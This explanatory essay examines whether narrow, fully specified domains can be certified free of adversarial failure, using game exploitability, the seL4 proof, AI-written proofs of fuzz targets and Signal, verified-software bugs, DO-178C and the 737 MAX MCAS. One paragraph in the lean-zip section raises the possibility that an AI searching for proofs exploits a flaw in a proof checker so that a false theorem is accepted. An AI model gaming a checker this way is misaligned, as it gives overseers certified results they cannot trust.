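# Can narrow, fully specified domains be certified free of adversarial failure?

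## What would it mean to certify a domain free of adversarial failure?

A system is free of adversarial failure when nobody can make it violate its requirements, whatever inputs they give it or moves they play against it. Engineers want this guarantee for software that many people depend on. It looks most attainable for software that operates in a small setting, such as the kernel of an operating system, cockpit equipment that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, or a program that plays a board game. A setting like these is called a *fully specified domain* because explicit rules can define every state, legal action and outcome.

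Complete rules do not guarantee that a program is free of adversarial failure. The rules of Go cover everything that can happen in a game, yet Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that programs that play far better than any human still lose to simple strategies. Separating the rules of a domain from the demands people make of a player within it helps explain how this is possible.

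### Rules and specifications

*The game of Go*, by Tromp and Taylor, gives a complete set of ten numbered rules for Go. Two players take turns colouring a point on a 19-by-19 grid, groups that no longer touch an empty point are removed, neither player may recreate an earlier position, and after two passes in a row the player with the larger area wins. A computer needs little more than this to play legally. But the rules don't specify which legal moves are good, so a program that throws away every group it builds still follows them perfectly.

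Certification also requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. For a board game it might be "never lose when moving first", and for a kernel, "never let one program read another program's memory". The specification applies to a *policy*, meaning the rule, program or network that picks an action in each state. An *adversary* is whoever chooses the inputs or opposing moves to make the policy fail, and an *adversarial failure* is a breach of the specification that an adversary can cause by allowed means. "Certifying a domain" is therefore shorthand for certifying that one policy meets one specification under one set of rules.

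People can agree completely on a domain's rules and still disagree about the specification. Tromp and Taylor's ten rules of Go, for example, do not determine what counts as robust play. Perfect play cannot be checked position by position, because the full board has far too many positions. Tseng and colleagues note that it is not obvious what robustness should mean for a Go program, and they settle on three demands weaker than perfect play: the program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, an attacker should need a great deal of computation to train an opponent that beats it, and the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by thinking longer.

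The choice of rulebook matters too. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an attacker against their own Go program. The attacker won because of the computer scoring rule, in positions that human players would have tidied up and counted as wins for the program.

### A claim about every opponent

Write *s* for the policy, *t* for the opponent's strategy, and *u*(*s*, *t*) for the result that the policy gets when the two meet, averaged over any dice or cards. If *c* is the result that the specification demands, the guarantee reads:

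> for every opponent strategy *t*, *u*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *c*.

This is demanding because *t* includes opponents who play badly, opponents who know the policy's every reply in advance, and strategies that nobody has thought of yet. The definition also covers systems with no opponent in the ordinary sense. For a kernel, *t* is any sequence of requests that other programs can send, and *u* is 1 if the kernel keeps to its specification throughout and 0 if it ever breaks it. The guarantee is then that *u* equals 1 for every *t*.

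To check the claim it is enough to look at the worst case. The *best response* to a policy is the opponent strategy that does it the most damage, and if the policy survives its best response it survives everybody. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let *v*\* be the most that any policy can secure against its own best response:

> *v*\* = max over *s* of min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*).

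Game theorists call *v*\* the value of the game. The *exploitability* of a policy is the distance by which its own worst case falls short of that value:

> *e*(*s*) = *v*\* − min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*).

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) gives the same definition in words, as the gap between the value of the game and a strategy's worst-case payoff. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) instead measures how much a best-responding adversary wins beyond its own game value. The two numbers are equal because one player's loss is the other's gain.

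Exploitability is never negative. A policy with *e*(*s*) = 0 meets the guarantee with *c* set to *v*\*, and no policy can meet a stricter one. The domain sets this limit, so if a specification requires more than *v*\*, a better policy will not help. In games with chance, the guarantee covers only the average result, so even a perfect poker strategy loses many hands.

### Proved, approved, bounded

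In everyday use, the word "certified" covers at least three claims. A guarantee is *proved* when a proof shows that it holds in every case. It is *approved* when a regulator accepts it. European Union aviation law uses the word in this second sense. *Article 1* (2018), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, defines certification as any form of recognition, "based on an appropriate assessment", that a product, person or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. The assessment may include proofs but need not. A guarantee is *bounded* when someone has shown that the policy fails by no more than a stated amount. In the notation above, *e*(*s*) ≤ ε for some known ε, so the policy gets at least *v*\* − ε against every opponent.

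A proof is most useful to other people if they can check it without redoing the work. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) applies this idea to ordinary programs. The program outputs a *certificate*, or witness, with each answer, and a separate checker confirms that the certificate establishes the answer. One example is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. If they can, the certificate is such a colouring. If they can't, it is a closed loop with an odd number of links, around which two colours cannot alternate. The program may be long and full of mistakes, but the checker can be short enough for people to trust it or prove it correct. Each of these certificates covers a single output, whereas a certificate for a policy has to cover its replies to every opponent, though it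 need not be much larger.

### Twenty-one stones

Ferguson's lecture notes, *Game Theory*, open with a game that illustrates this. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The specification is that the player who moves first must win.

Ferguson works backward from the end. With one, two or three stones left, the player to move takes them all. With four left, every move leaves one, two or three, so the player to move loses. From five, six or seven a player can leave four, and wins. Eight is lost again, because every move from it leaves five, six or seven. The losing piles turn out to be the multiples of 4, and once the pattern is visible the list is unnecessary:

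> The player leaves the opponent a multiple of 4 stones. Whenever the opponent takes *k* stones, the player takes 4 − *k*, which leaves a multiple of 4 again. When the pile reaches 0, the player has taken the last stone.

The right opening move from 21 is therefore to take one. Even in this small game, an opponent who settles in advance on one reply for each pile from 1 to 20 has 774,840,978 strategies to choose from. Playing the policy against each of them would prove that it always wins. Ferguson's backward list proves the same thing with about twenty entries, and the argument about multiples of 4 does so with three possible replies, for a pile of any size. The argument also covers opponents who remember earlier moves or toss coins, because it doesn't depend on how the opponent chose *k*.

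No policy guarantees a win for a player who has to open from 20 stones, because the opponent can then use the winning policy. A winning policy for 21 stones also does not need a sensible plan for a pile of 12, because the player using it never has to move from there. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call a player who gets the best possible result from the starting position a champion, and one who finds the best move in every legal position an expert.

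Their illustration comes from Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the game starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The champion only has to know to open by taking both counters from the larger heap, because every move after that takes one counter and leaves the players no real choice. An expert who takes over partway through such a game has to tell whether the number of single counters is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. Zhou and Riis trained programs in the style of AlphaZero, which learn by playing against themselves, and found them proficient at Nim only with fewer than ten heaps, although the winning rule can be stated in one sentence using binary arithmetic.

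Not every game has a certificate as short as this one. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model directly write the weights of small game-playing networks. For three-pile Nim with up to seven counters in a pile, the model encoded the arithmetic rule in a network of 4,323 weights, and an exhaustive check confirmed that the network never lost from a winning position. Wythoff's game is two-pile Nim with one added kind of move, taking the same number from both piles. It also has an exact formula, but the formula involves the golden ratio, and no small circuit of this type reproduces it for piles of every size. The network for Wythoff's game needed 57 stored entries for 64 positions.

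### One bad move

Suppose we introduce one error into the winning policy, so that with six stones left it takes one instead of two. It still moves first from 21 stones and otherwise leaves a multiple of 4 whenever it can. If it ever faces four stones, where every move loses against good play, it takes one.

Whatever the opponent does early on, this policy leaves 20, 16, 12 and then 8. To beat it from there, the opponent has to take two, which leaves six. The policy then makes its mistake and leaves five. The opponent has to take one, the policy takes one of the remaining four, and the opponent has to take all three that are left. Any other choice at any of these three turns lets the policy win. An opponent who picks uniformly at random among the legal moves therefore wins one game in 27 (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3), while an adversary who knows to take two, then one, then three wins every game.

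If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the policy averages 26/27, about 0.96, against the random opponent. Its worst case is 0 and the value of the game is 1, so its exploitability is 1, the maximum. The line "two, one, three" is a certificate of failure that anyone can check in a minute.

The 0.96 figure measures *average-case* performance, the expected result over a stated mix of opponents. Exploitability depends on *worst-case* performance, the result against the most damaging opponent. The average is the right measure if real opponents behave like the test mix, but an adversary doesn't choose its moves from that mix. The average can approach a perfect score without any improvement in the worst case. Suppose the policy also tracks the opponent's moves, and errs at six stones only if the opponent has taken two at every turn so far. A random opponent now has to make the right choice six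 times in a row and wins one game in 729, while the adversary still wins every game.

Real programs show the same gap. Garrido Merchán also tested a hand-built network for Connect Four on the standard board, which has too many positions to check one by one. It won between 99.5 and 99.8 per cent of its games against random play but lost all 800 games against a program that looked four moves ahead. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents reward agents that exploit those opponents' quirks while remaining open to attack themselves.

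Testing against a strong opponent is also not enough, because a strong opponent is rarely a best response. A strategy designed to be safe against everyone isn't designed to exploit a particular player's weaknesses. In a small poker game called Leduc, Timbers and colleagues played a nearly unexploitable strategy against a weak learned one. The strong strategy won, but it won only 30 per cent as much as a best response would have. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each option a third of the time cannot lose on average, but only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

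### Looking for the worst opponent

In the stones game, anyone can find the best response to a fixed policy by hand, because the opponent faces a one-player puzzle that can be worked backward like the original game. The same method requires a pass through the whole game, which is impractical for heads-up no-limit poker, with around 10^160 decision points. Timbers and colleagues therefore train an opponent to beat one fixed policy. Their method also addresses the complaint that exploitability rates a strong chess program with a single losing line the same as a program that always resigns. The amount of training an attacker needs distinguishes the two programs.

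But a trained attacker can only establish a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Proving an upper bound requires showing that no opponent can do more damage, and an attacker's failure to do more is weak evidence of that. Timbers and colleagues tested their method on a simplified form of poker, against crude strategies whose true worst case they could calculate. One strategy calls every bet. Its worst-case loss, summed over the two seats, is 2.33 big blinds a game (the big blind is the larger of the forced opening bets). The trained attacker found a loss of 1.61, and an older search method built around poker heuristics found 2.31. Against a strategy that plays at random, the trained attacker found 8.71 of a possible 8.80, while the older method found only 5.69. A tester who took 5.69 as the most the random strategy could lose would have set the bound too low.

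## What do machine-checked proofs of software guarantee?

Failed attacks leave a program's worst case unknown. In *formal verification*, engineers state the program's specification in mathematical logic and prove that the program meets it on every input. The proofs are too long for people to check reliably, so a program called a proof assistant checks each step. According to Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, testing supports claims that something exists, such as an input that breaks the program, while proofs support claims about all inputs.

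That guarantee is always conditional, because a proof concerns a mathematical description of the program and the machine that runs it, and a mistake in the description can leave the real program open to attack. A proof's *trusted base* is everything it assumes to be correct without checking. Disputes about what verified software guarantees are mostly about the size of this base and whether the specification requires the right behavior.

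### From specification to machine code

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode and has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program running on it. A microkernel keeps this privileged code small and runs device drivers as ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed to be the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel behaves exactly as specified. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. The adversary is any program running on the kernel, and its moves are the requests it can send to the kernel, in any order.

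Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels of detail:

1. The *abstract specification* defines the effect of every request and every interrupt, including how a program must encode what it asks for. It leaves out how the kernel brings the effect about.
2. The *executable specification* adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote it as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated the prototype into the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.
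3. The C code is the kernel that people actually run. The team wrote it by hand, partly for speed and partly because Haskell programs need support software much bigger than the kernel itself.

A *refinement proof* connects each level to the one above it. It establishes that whatever the lower level can do, the upper level permits. Take the part of a kernel that decides which program runs next. An abstract specification might describe a set of waiting programs, from which the kernel picks one. In C the same set could be a doubly linked list, a chain in which every entry stores the memory addresses of the entries before and after it. To connect the two, define a relation *R*(*a*, *c*), which holds when the chain in memory state *c* contains exactly the programs in the abstract set *a*. It has to hold when the kernel starts, and every step of the C code has to preserve it:

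> If *R*(*a*, *c*) holds and the C code moves from *c* to *c*′, then the specification allows a move from *a* to some *a*′ for which *R*(*a*′, *c*′) holds.

Applying this step by step covers runs of any length and any sequence of requests. The proof of the winning policy for the 21 stones uses the same kind of argument.

An *invariant* is a condition that every step preserves, and about 80 per cent of the properties in the seL4 proof concern preserving invariants. Proving them takes a lot of work. In a doubly linked list, for example, every backward link must point to the right entry, and the team had to rule out that any other function in the kernel, however unrelated, accidentally overwrites one of those links. Adding an entry also breaks the invariant for a moment, and if an interrupt arrives then, other code may run on a broken list.

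The team therefore designed the kernel to suit the proof. It runs with interrupts mostly switched off. It leaves the policy for allocating memory to ordinary programs, so the proof needs to cover only the mechanism. The proof also covers only a single processor, because proofs about parallel programs are much harder. Even so, the proof took about 20 person-years, nearly half of them spent on tools and libraries, while designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. The proof came to about 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of C.

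In return, many properties of the short abstract specification carry over to the C code without further work. If the specification never lets a program write where it has no authority, neither does the C code. Refinement also excludes mistakes that nobody listed. The C code cannot contain a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data, because the specification does not permit that behaviour. For the same reason, it cannot leak memory, raise arithmetic exceptions or use pointers that point nowhere.

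The seL4 project has since extended the proof to show that the specification enforces integrity (no program changes data without authority), availability (no program interferes with another's access to resources) and confidentiality (no program obtains another's data without authority). It has also extended the proof to the compiled machine code, which automatic tools compare with the C code to catch compiler errors. These extra proofs exist only for some processors and configurations.

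### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

The project publishes its trusted base. The main items in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* are:

- about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors), which mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware
- about 1,200 lines of boot code, which bring the kernel into its initial state
- the management of the processor's caches and of its store of recent address translations
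- the hardware, which has to behave as the model predicts and be free of tampering
- devices that access memory without going through the processor, which have to be absent or well behaved
- the proof assistant, and the consistency of the logic it uses

The makers consider the last item the least likely to cause trouble. All Isabelle proofs must pass through a small core, and a separate, simple program can check them again. The other items are easier for an adversary to exploit. Many network cards and disk controllers write to memory directly, and an adversary who controls the driver of such a device could have it overwrite the kernel. The theorem does not exclude this, so anyone who builds on seL4 has to verify those drivers too or leave the devices out.

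Virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs from one another, can also affect how the kernel reads its own memory. The seL4 team assumed that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and justified this by proving a set of conditions on the kernel's behaviour. But the proof assistant cannot check whether the set is complete, so the team writes, "You have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

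Most of these gaps reflect limited effort rather than limits of the method. A machine-checked proof of xv6, a small teaching kernel, covers the boot code, the assembly instructions, address translation and devices that access memory directly. The proof is about the bytes of the finished kernel file, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted either. The hardware still does, because no theorem can establish that a physical chip matches its mathematical model. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory can also void the guarantee of any proof.

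### Proofs written by AI

Few projects could devote 20 person-years to verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents evidence that this obstacle is disappearing. In October 2026, Anthropic worked with the verification firm Theorem and used its model Claude to prove properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries.

Anthropic and Theorem turned existing software tests into specifications for Claude to prove. The tests came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which checks open-source libraries with a *fuzzer*, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Each library has small test programs that feed a string of bytes into one part of it. Claude had to prove that no input causes a failure, including inputs the fuzzer never tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic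 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing can only sample them.

Claude's proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Nobody needs to read the proofs, because the proof assistant Rocq checks them.

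Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs along the way, OpenNET reports, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. OSS-Fuzz had already been testing the same libraries and had missed these bugs, which is good evidence that the proofs achieve something testing did not.

However, "does not crash" is a weak specification, since a library could satisfy it while misreading every file. Claude proved a stronger property of the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format, that it conforms to the format's published standard. Such a proof needs a standard precise enough to translate into logic, and many libraries have no such standard.

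The proofs are also limited to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set, and combined with musl, a compact version of the support code that C programs rely on. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a more elaborate version. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, compares the two setups on a small routine that checks whether two pieces of text are equal. With musl on RISC-V, the routine takes 14 instructions, including 4 branches. The version that glibc selected on Leip's x86 processor takes 316 instructions, including 45 jumps.

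Leip's project, which started in mid-September 2026, nevertheless produced a published x86 proof by the end of October. The proof covers a program's execution from when Linux launches it until it exits. It assumes that the program runs on the exact processor of the development machine, that the operating system does not refuse requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it while it runs. It also permits the program to crash while glibc is starting up. An assumption like the first is easy to overlook, because a user with a different processor has the same program without the guarantee.

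### Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind took on a more ambitious specification. The Signal protocol encrypts messages in the Signal app and several others, and the adversary is anyone who intercepts the traffic or steals a key. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved that Signal's own software library provides four kinds of protection:

- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
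- Authentication: neither of them can be talking to an impostor without noticing.
- Forward secrecy: a key stolen today does not open earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: a conversation becomes private again after an attacker has temporarily had access to a device.

AI models and researchers together translated these goals into Lean, another proof assistant, and human experts reviewed every specification. Teams of AI agents then wrote the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that checks each step, confirmed it against the approved specification. Other agents audited the result and marked places that deserved a second look. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind's figure of one per cent for the share these agents passed on to people.

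The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a small checker can confirm without anyone reading them. People still have to read the trusted base, which contains about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the ARM processor executes instructions. The trusted base is three times as long as seL4's C code, and a mistake in it could invalidate the result without the checker detecting it.

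To find out whether the specification could tell good code from bad, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the library. According to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the system produced a checked proof in each case that the altered version was insecure. This test is useful because a specification can demand so little that flawed code satisfies it, and one that weak would have accepted both altered versions. But two known bugs test only the parts of the specification that concern them.

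The project took four weeks, and nine people signed the technical report. Comparing this with the 20 person-years spent on seL4 exaggerates the reduction in labor, because the seL4 team had to build many of its tools first and specified everything its kernel does. DeepMind proved ten theorems about selected properties and drew partly on earlier verification of Signal. The computing is also expensive, and Chaudhuri told Wired that there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover the world's software. Even after generous allowances for the differences between the projects, going from years to weeks is a large change.

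Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced that the result covers Signal's core protections down to machine instructions. That is accurate, but it is a narrower claim than "Signal is secure". DeepMind verified a small program built around the library's code for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). The proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation or the use of one account on several devices, and it assumes that the basic encryption methods are sound. WhatsApp uses the same protocol but different software, so the theorems do not apply to it.

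### How verified software fails

An adversary can get past a correct proof if the specification is wrong, if the model leaves out something about the machine, or if the trusted base contains a bug. There are real examples of each.

Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, reported a wrong specification in libcrux, a library that its developers present as formally verified. Part of libcrux implements ML-KEM, a method defined in a US government standard by which two computers agree on a secret key, and which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Since its first version in August 2024, the formal specification in libcrux had computed a different function from the standard. A finished proof would have established that the code computes the wrong function, but nobody had finished one. The developers had marked the module as *admitted*, an instruction to the proof assistant to accept its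 claims without proof, so the mismatch went unnoticed. A file in the project still listed the module as verified.

A specification can also be correct and still cover too little. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software, in the language of the proof assistant Lean, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that decompression undoes compression. For any data *d* under one gigabyte,

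> decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*.

On its own, this equation requires very little, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The further proofs in lean-zip about the compression format are needed to exclude them. The equation also covers only files that the compressor produced, but an adversary can send any file.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), a programmer describes how a Claude agent attacked lean-zip over a weekend in 2026. The programmer had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent found a bug in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, about which nothing had been proved. This part does not check the size listed for an archive's contents, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes makes the program request that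 much memory and crash.

The same 156-byte file led to a bug in the trusted base. Programs written in Lean depend on a *runtime*, support code in C++ that among other things reserves memory for them. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit processor wraps around to zero at 2^64. If a file declares the largest possible size, *n* = 2^64 − 1, the sum comes to

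> 24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23.

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into that space. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 until then, so it was also in every Lean 4 program that stored data this way, regardless of what had been proved about the program.

A bug in a proof assistant's kernel would be worse, because it could let a false theorem through. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false statement, and the guarantee of every machine-checked proof depends on the checker being sound. A human mathematician is unlikely to stumble on a flaw in the kernel and build a proof around it. An AI system that tries millions of steps until the checker accepts one is more likely to do so, even without intending to cheat, and in that respect it resembles an adversary of the checker. Keles writes that people now discuss new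 Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, and that comparator, a tool for validating Lean proofs, is becoming standard.

Gaps in the model are the hardest to close, because nothing in the code is wrong. Two programs that share a processor also share its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. One program can time how quickly its own data comes back and infer which addresses the other has used. If those addresses depend on a secret key, the key gradually leaks through this *timing channel*. The seL4 confidentiality theorem covers information stored in the kernel but not timing, and the kernel's makers write that their model does not capture every channel. DeepMind likewise left timing and power consumption out of the Signal proofs, so in both cases secrets could leak through channels the proofs omit, even though the theorems are true.

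### Outside the proof, and fewer

Defenders of verification point out that such bugs are outside what anyone proved, and that verified software has fewer of them than other software.

The first part of the answer fits every case above. Nobody had verified the archive reader in lean-zip, the Lean runtime, or the libcrux module. After Symbolic Software published its findings, the libcrux developers replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes this, and the project's own status file had counted the module as verified. If developers may draw the boundary of the verified code after a bug appears, they can always put the bug outside it. The answer is therefore convincing only when developers fixed the boundary in advance, as seL4's makers did with their list of assumptions and DeepMind did with its list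 of exclusions. Keles would go further and abolish the phrase "formally verified software", so that people have to name the program and the properties they verified.

For the second part, the best evidence comes from compilers, which translate source code into machine code. Csmith is a tool that generates random C programs to find compiler bugs. Its developers tested many compilers with it, including CompCert, which has a correctness proof. In an excerpt quoted by the seL4 project, they report spending about six years of processor time on CompCert without finding any of the middle-stage bugs they had found in every other compiler. The comparison is fair because they tested every compiler with the same tool. They did find bugs in CompCert's front end, which had no proof, according to kirancodes.me.

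seL4 provides a comparison within a single project. Its makers report no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009, through more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period they found defects in configurations without a proof, such as the version for several processors, and small ones in every kind of code that the proof takes on trust. The same people wrote all of it, so skill does not explain the difference. The difficulty of the code might explain some of it, since software for several processors is harder to get right, and the count comes from the project itself.

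The attack on lean-zip is weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it looks. The agent's fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times without finding a memory error in the Lean code, but the Lean language prevents most such errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem, and the unverified archive reader had no memory error either. The theorems add a guarantee that the output is correct, which a search for crashes barely tests.

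All these records also date from a time when proofs were hard to produce. As Keles observes, readers could assume that a verified compiler or kernel had a meaningful specification, because researchers had spent years on it and risked their reputations, and others had reviewed the result and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and most of it will get no such scrutiny. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the model. A library may have a flawless proof, but if an AI model drafted its specification last week, seL4's record is no evidence that the specification is right.

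Having fewer bugs offers limited reassurance against an adversary, because it is an average-case measure. A single 156-byte file was enough to crash lean-zip, and an attacker who has that file can cause the crash every time.

The stronger argument for proof is that it limits where such a file can exist. An attacker on seL4 can ignore the verified C code and study the boot code, the assembly, the caches and the devices, and defenders can concentrate on the same places. The seL4 project tests its hardware interfaces heavily for this reason. It also tests the verified code to check whether the specification matches what the developers meant. No proof can settle that question, and its difficulty depends on the domain. Anyone can see that the specification for the game of 21 stones is right, but somebody has to understand 26,000 lines to be equally sure about Signal.

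## What does a regulator's approval attest?

Airlines rely on software that nobody has proved correct. Before a new type of aircraft enters service, a regulator reviews evidence of how its makers developed and tested the software on board. The regulator is EASA in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both accept the same standard for this evidence, which the American standards body RTCA publishes as DO-178C and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C.

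DO-178C sets objectives for the development process and lists the records that developers must keep, but it does not specify what any particular program should do. A regulator who approves software under it judges that the developers did enough of the right work, given the harm a failure could cause. The theorem about seL4, by contrast, concerns the kernel's behaviour, regardless of who wrote it or how.

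### Levels, requirements and coverage

Engineers first list the ways in which each function of the aircraft can fail and classify each failure by its worst effect. The class determines the software's *level*, which determines how much evidence the developers must provide.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
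| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: much higher workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | every statement |
| D | Minor: slight inconvenience or extra work | no strict limit | no coverage target |
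| E | None | none | nothing |

The rates come from the safety rules for large aircraft and apply to a whole function, including its equipment. DO-178C does not give a failure rate for software at any level.

Developers next write requirements for the software, refine them into detailed ones and write code from those. They record links from every requirement to its code and tests, and from every piece of code back to a requirement. They have to remove or justify any code without a requirement, because it might do something nobody asked for.

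The tests also come from the requirements. While they run, a tool measures *structural coverage*, the share of the code that they exercise. If some code never runs, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code is superfluous. Consider a warning system with this rule:

> if (near and closing) or manual, then warn.

One test that sets off the warning runs every statement, which is enough for Level C. Level B also needs a test in which the warning stays silent. For Level A, the developers must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome while the other two stay the same. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough: near and closing, closing only, near only, and near with the manual switch on. The first and second differ only in "near", the first and third only in "closing", and the third and fourth only in "manual", and the outcome changes within each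 pair. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the second test would expose the mistake. All four tests could miss a wrong number in the definition of "near", which is one reason DO-178C also calls for tests at and beyond the limits of each input.

A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. The method of proof must be sound, and the developers must justify every assumption behind it. Airbus had replaced some tests of A380 software with proofs before the supplement appeared. Developers still have to run tests on the real processor, because a proof concerns a model of it. DO-333 does not require proof, and a manufacturer can get Level A software approved without any.

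### Three billion hours

Regulators look at the process because testing cannot establish the rates in the table. Let *p* be the chance that a system fails in any one hour, and assume that the hours are independent. The chance of *n* hours without a failure is then

> (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*).

If the testers see no failure, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every value of *p* that would have made such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. At the borderline e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so the upper bound on the failure rate is

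> *p* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

To bring this bound down to one in a billion, the testers need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand test rigs running continuously would take 340 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers then fix the fault, they have a new program, and the hours logged with the old one no longer strictly count. A feasible campaign of 10,000 hours supports a bound of 3 in 10,000, which is 300,000 times too weak.

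Engineers reach such figures for hardware by duplicating it. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Running two copies of one program doesn't help, because they contain the same mistakes and fail on the same inputs.

Fatal airliner accidents caused by coding errors are very rare. This record is good evidence for DO-178C in ordinary flying, but much weaker evidence about sabotage. The 3/*n* bound has the same limitation, because it holds only if inputs occur as often in service as they did in testing. If just one of the 2^64 possible 64-bit inputs makes a program fail, testers who try a million random inputs a second for a century have a chance of about one in 6,000 of finding it, but an adversary who works it out from the code can cause the failure at will.

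DO-178C leaves deliberate attacks to separate airworthiness security standards. Its robustness tests check how software responds to abnormal inputs, but testers choose those inputs by working from a list of requirements, and nobody has to show that they found the worst one.

### The assumption behind MCAS

The whole process depends on the first step, in which engineers decide how bad each failure would be. Boeing made a fatal mistake at this step with the 737 MAX.

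The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handles when its nose is high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that air was meeting the wing at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

In its safety assessment, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would notice the tail moving within seconds and counteract it with a familiar procedure. Because of that rating, Boeing could let MCAS depend on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. Late in development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA engineers who reviewed MCAS did not know about the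 increase.

In October 2018 a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The pilots pulled the nose up and MCAS pushed it down again more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to unwanted MCAS activations in a simulator, but US accident investigators found that it had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. Both crews had to work out what was happening while several of these alarms were going off.

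Tracing and coverage could not have caught this, because MCAS met its requirements. A machine-checked proof that the code met those requirements would also have been correct. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the requirements. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once per event and cannot move the tail further than the pilots can counteract.

Neither accident involved an adversary, but anyone who could have falsified that one sensor's signal could have caused the same dive, so the approved aircraft had an adversarial failure in the sense used here. The approval attested that Boeing and the FAA had followed a procedure, which was based on a false assumption about pilots.

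### When nobody wrote the requirement

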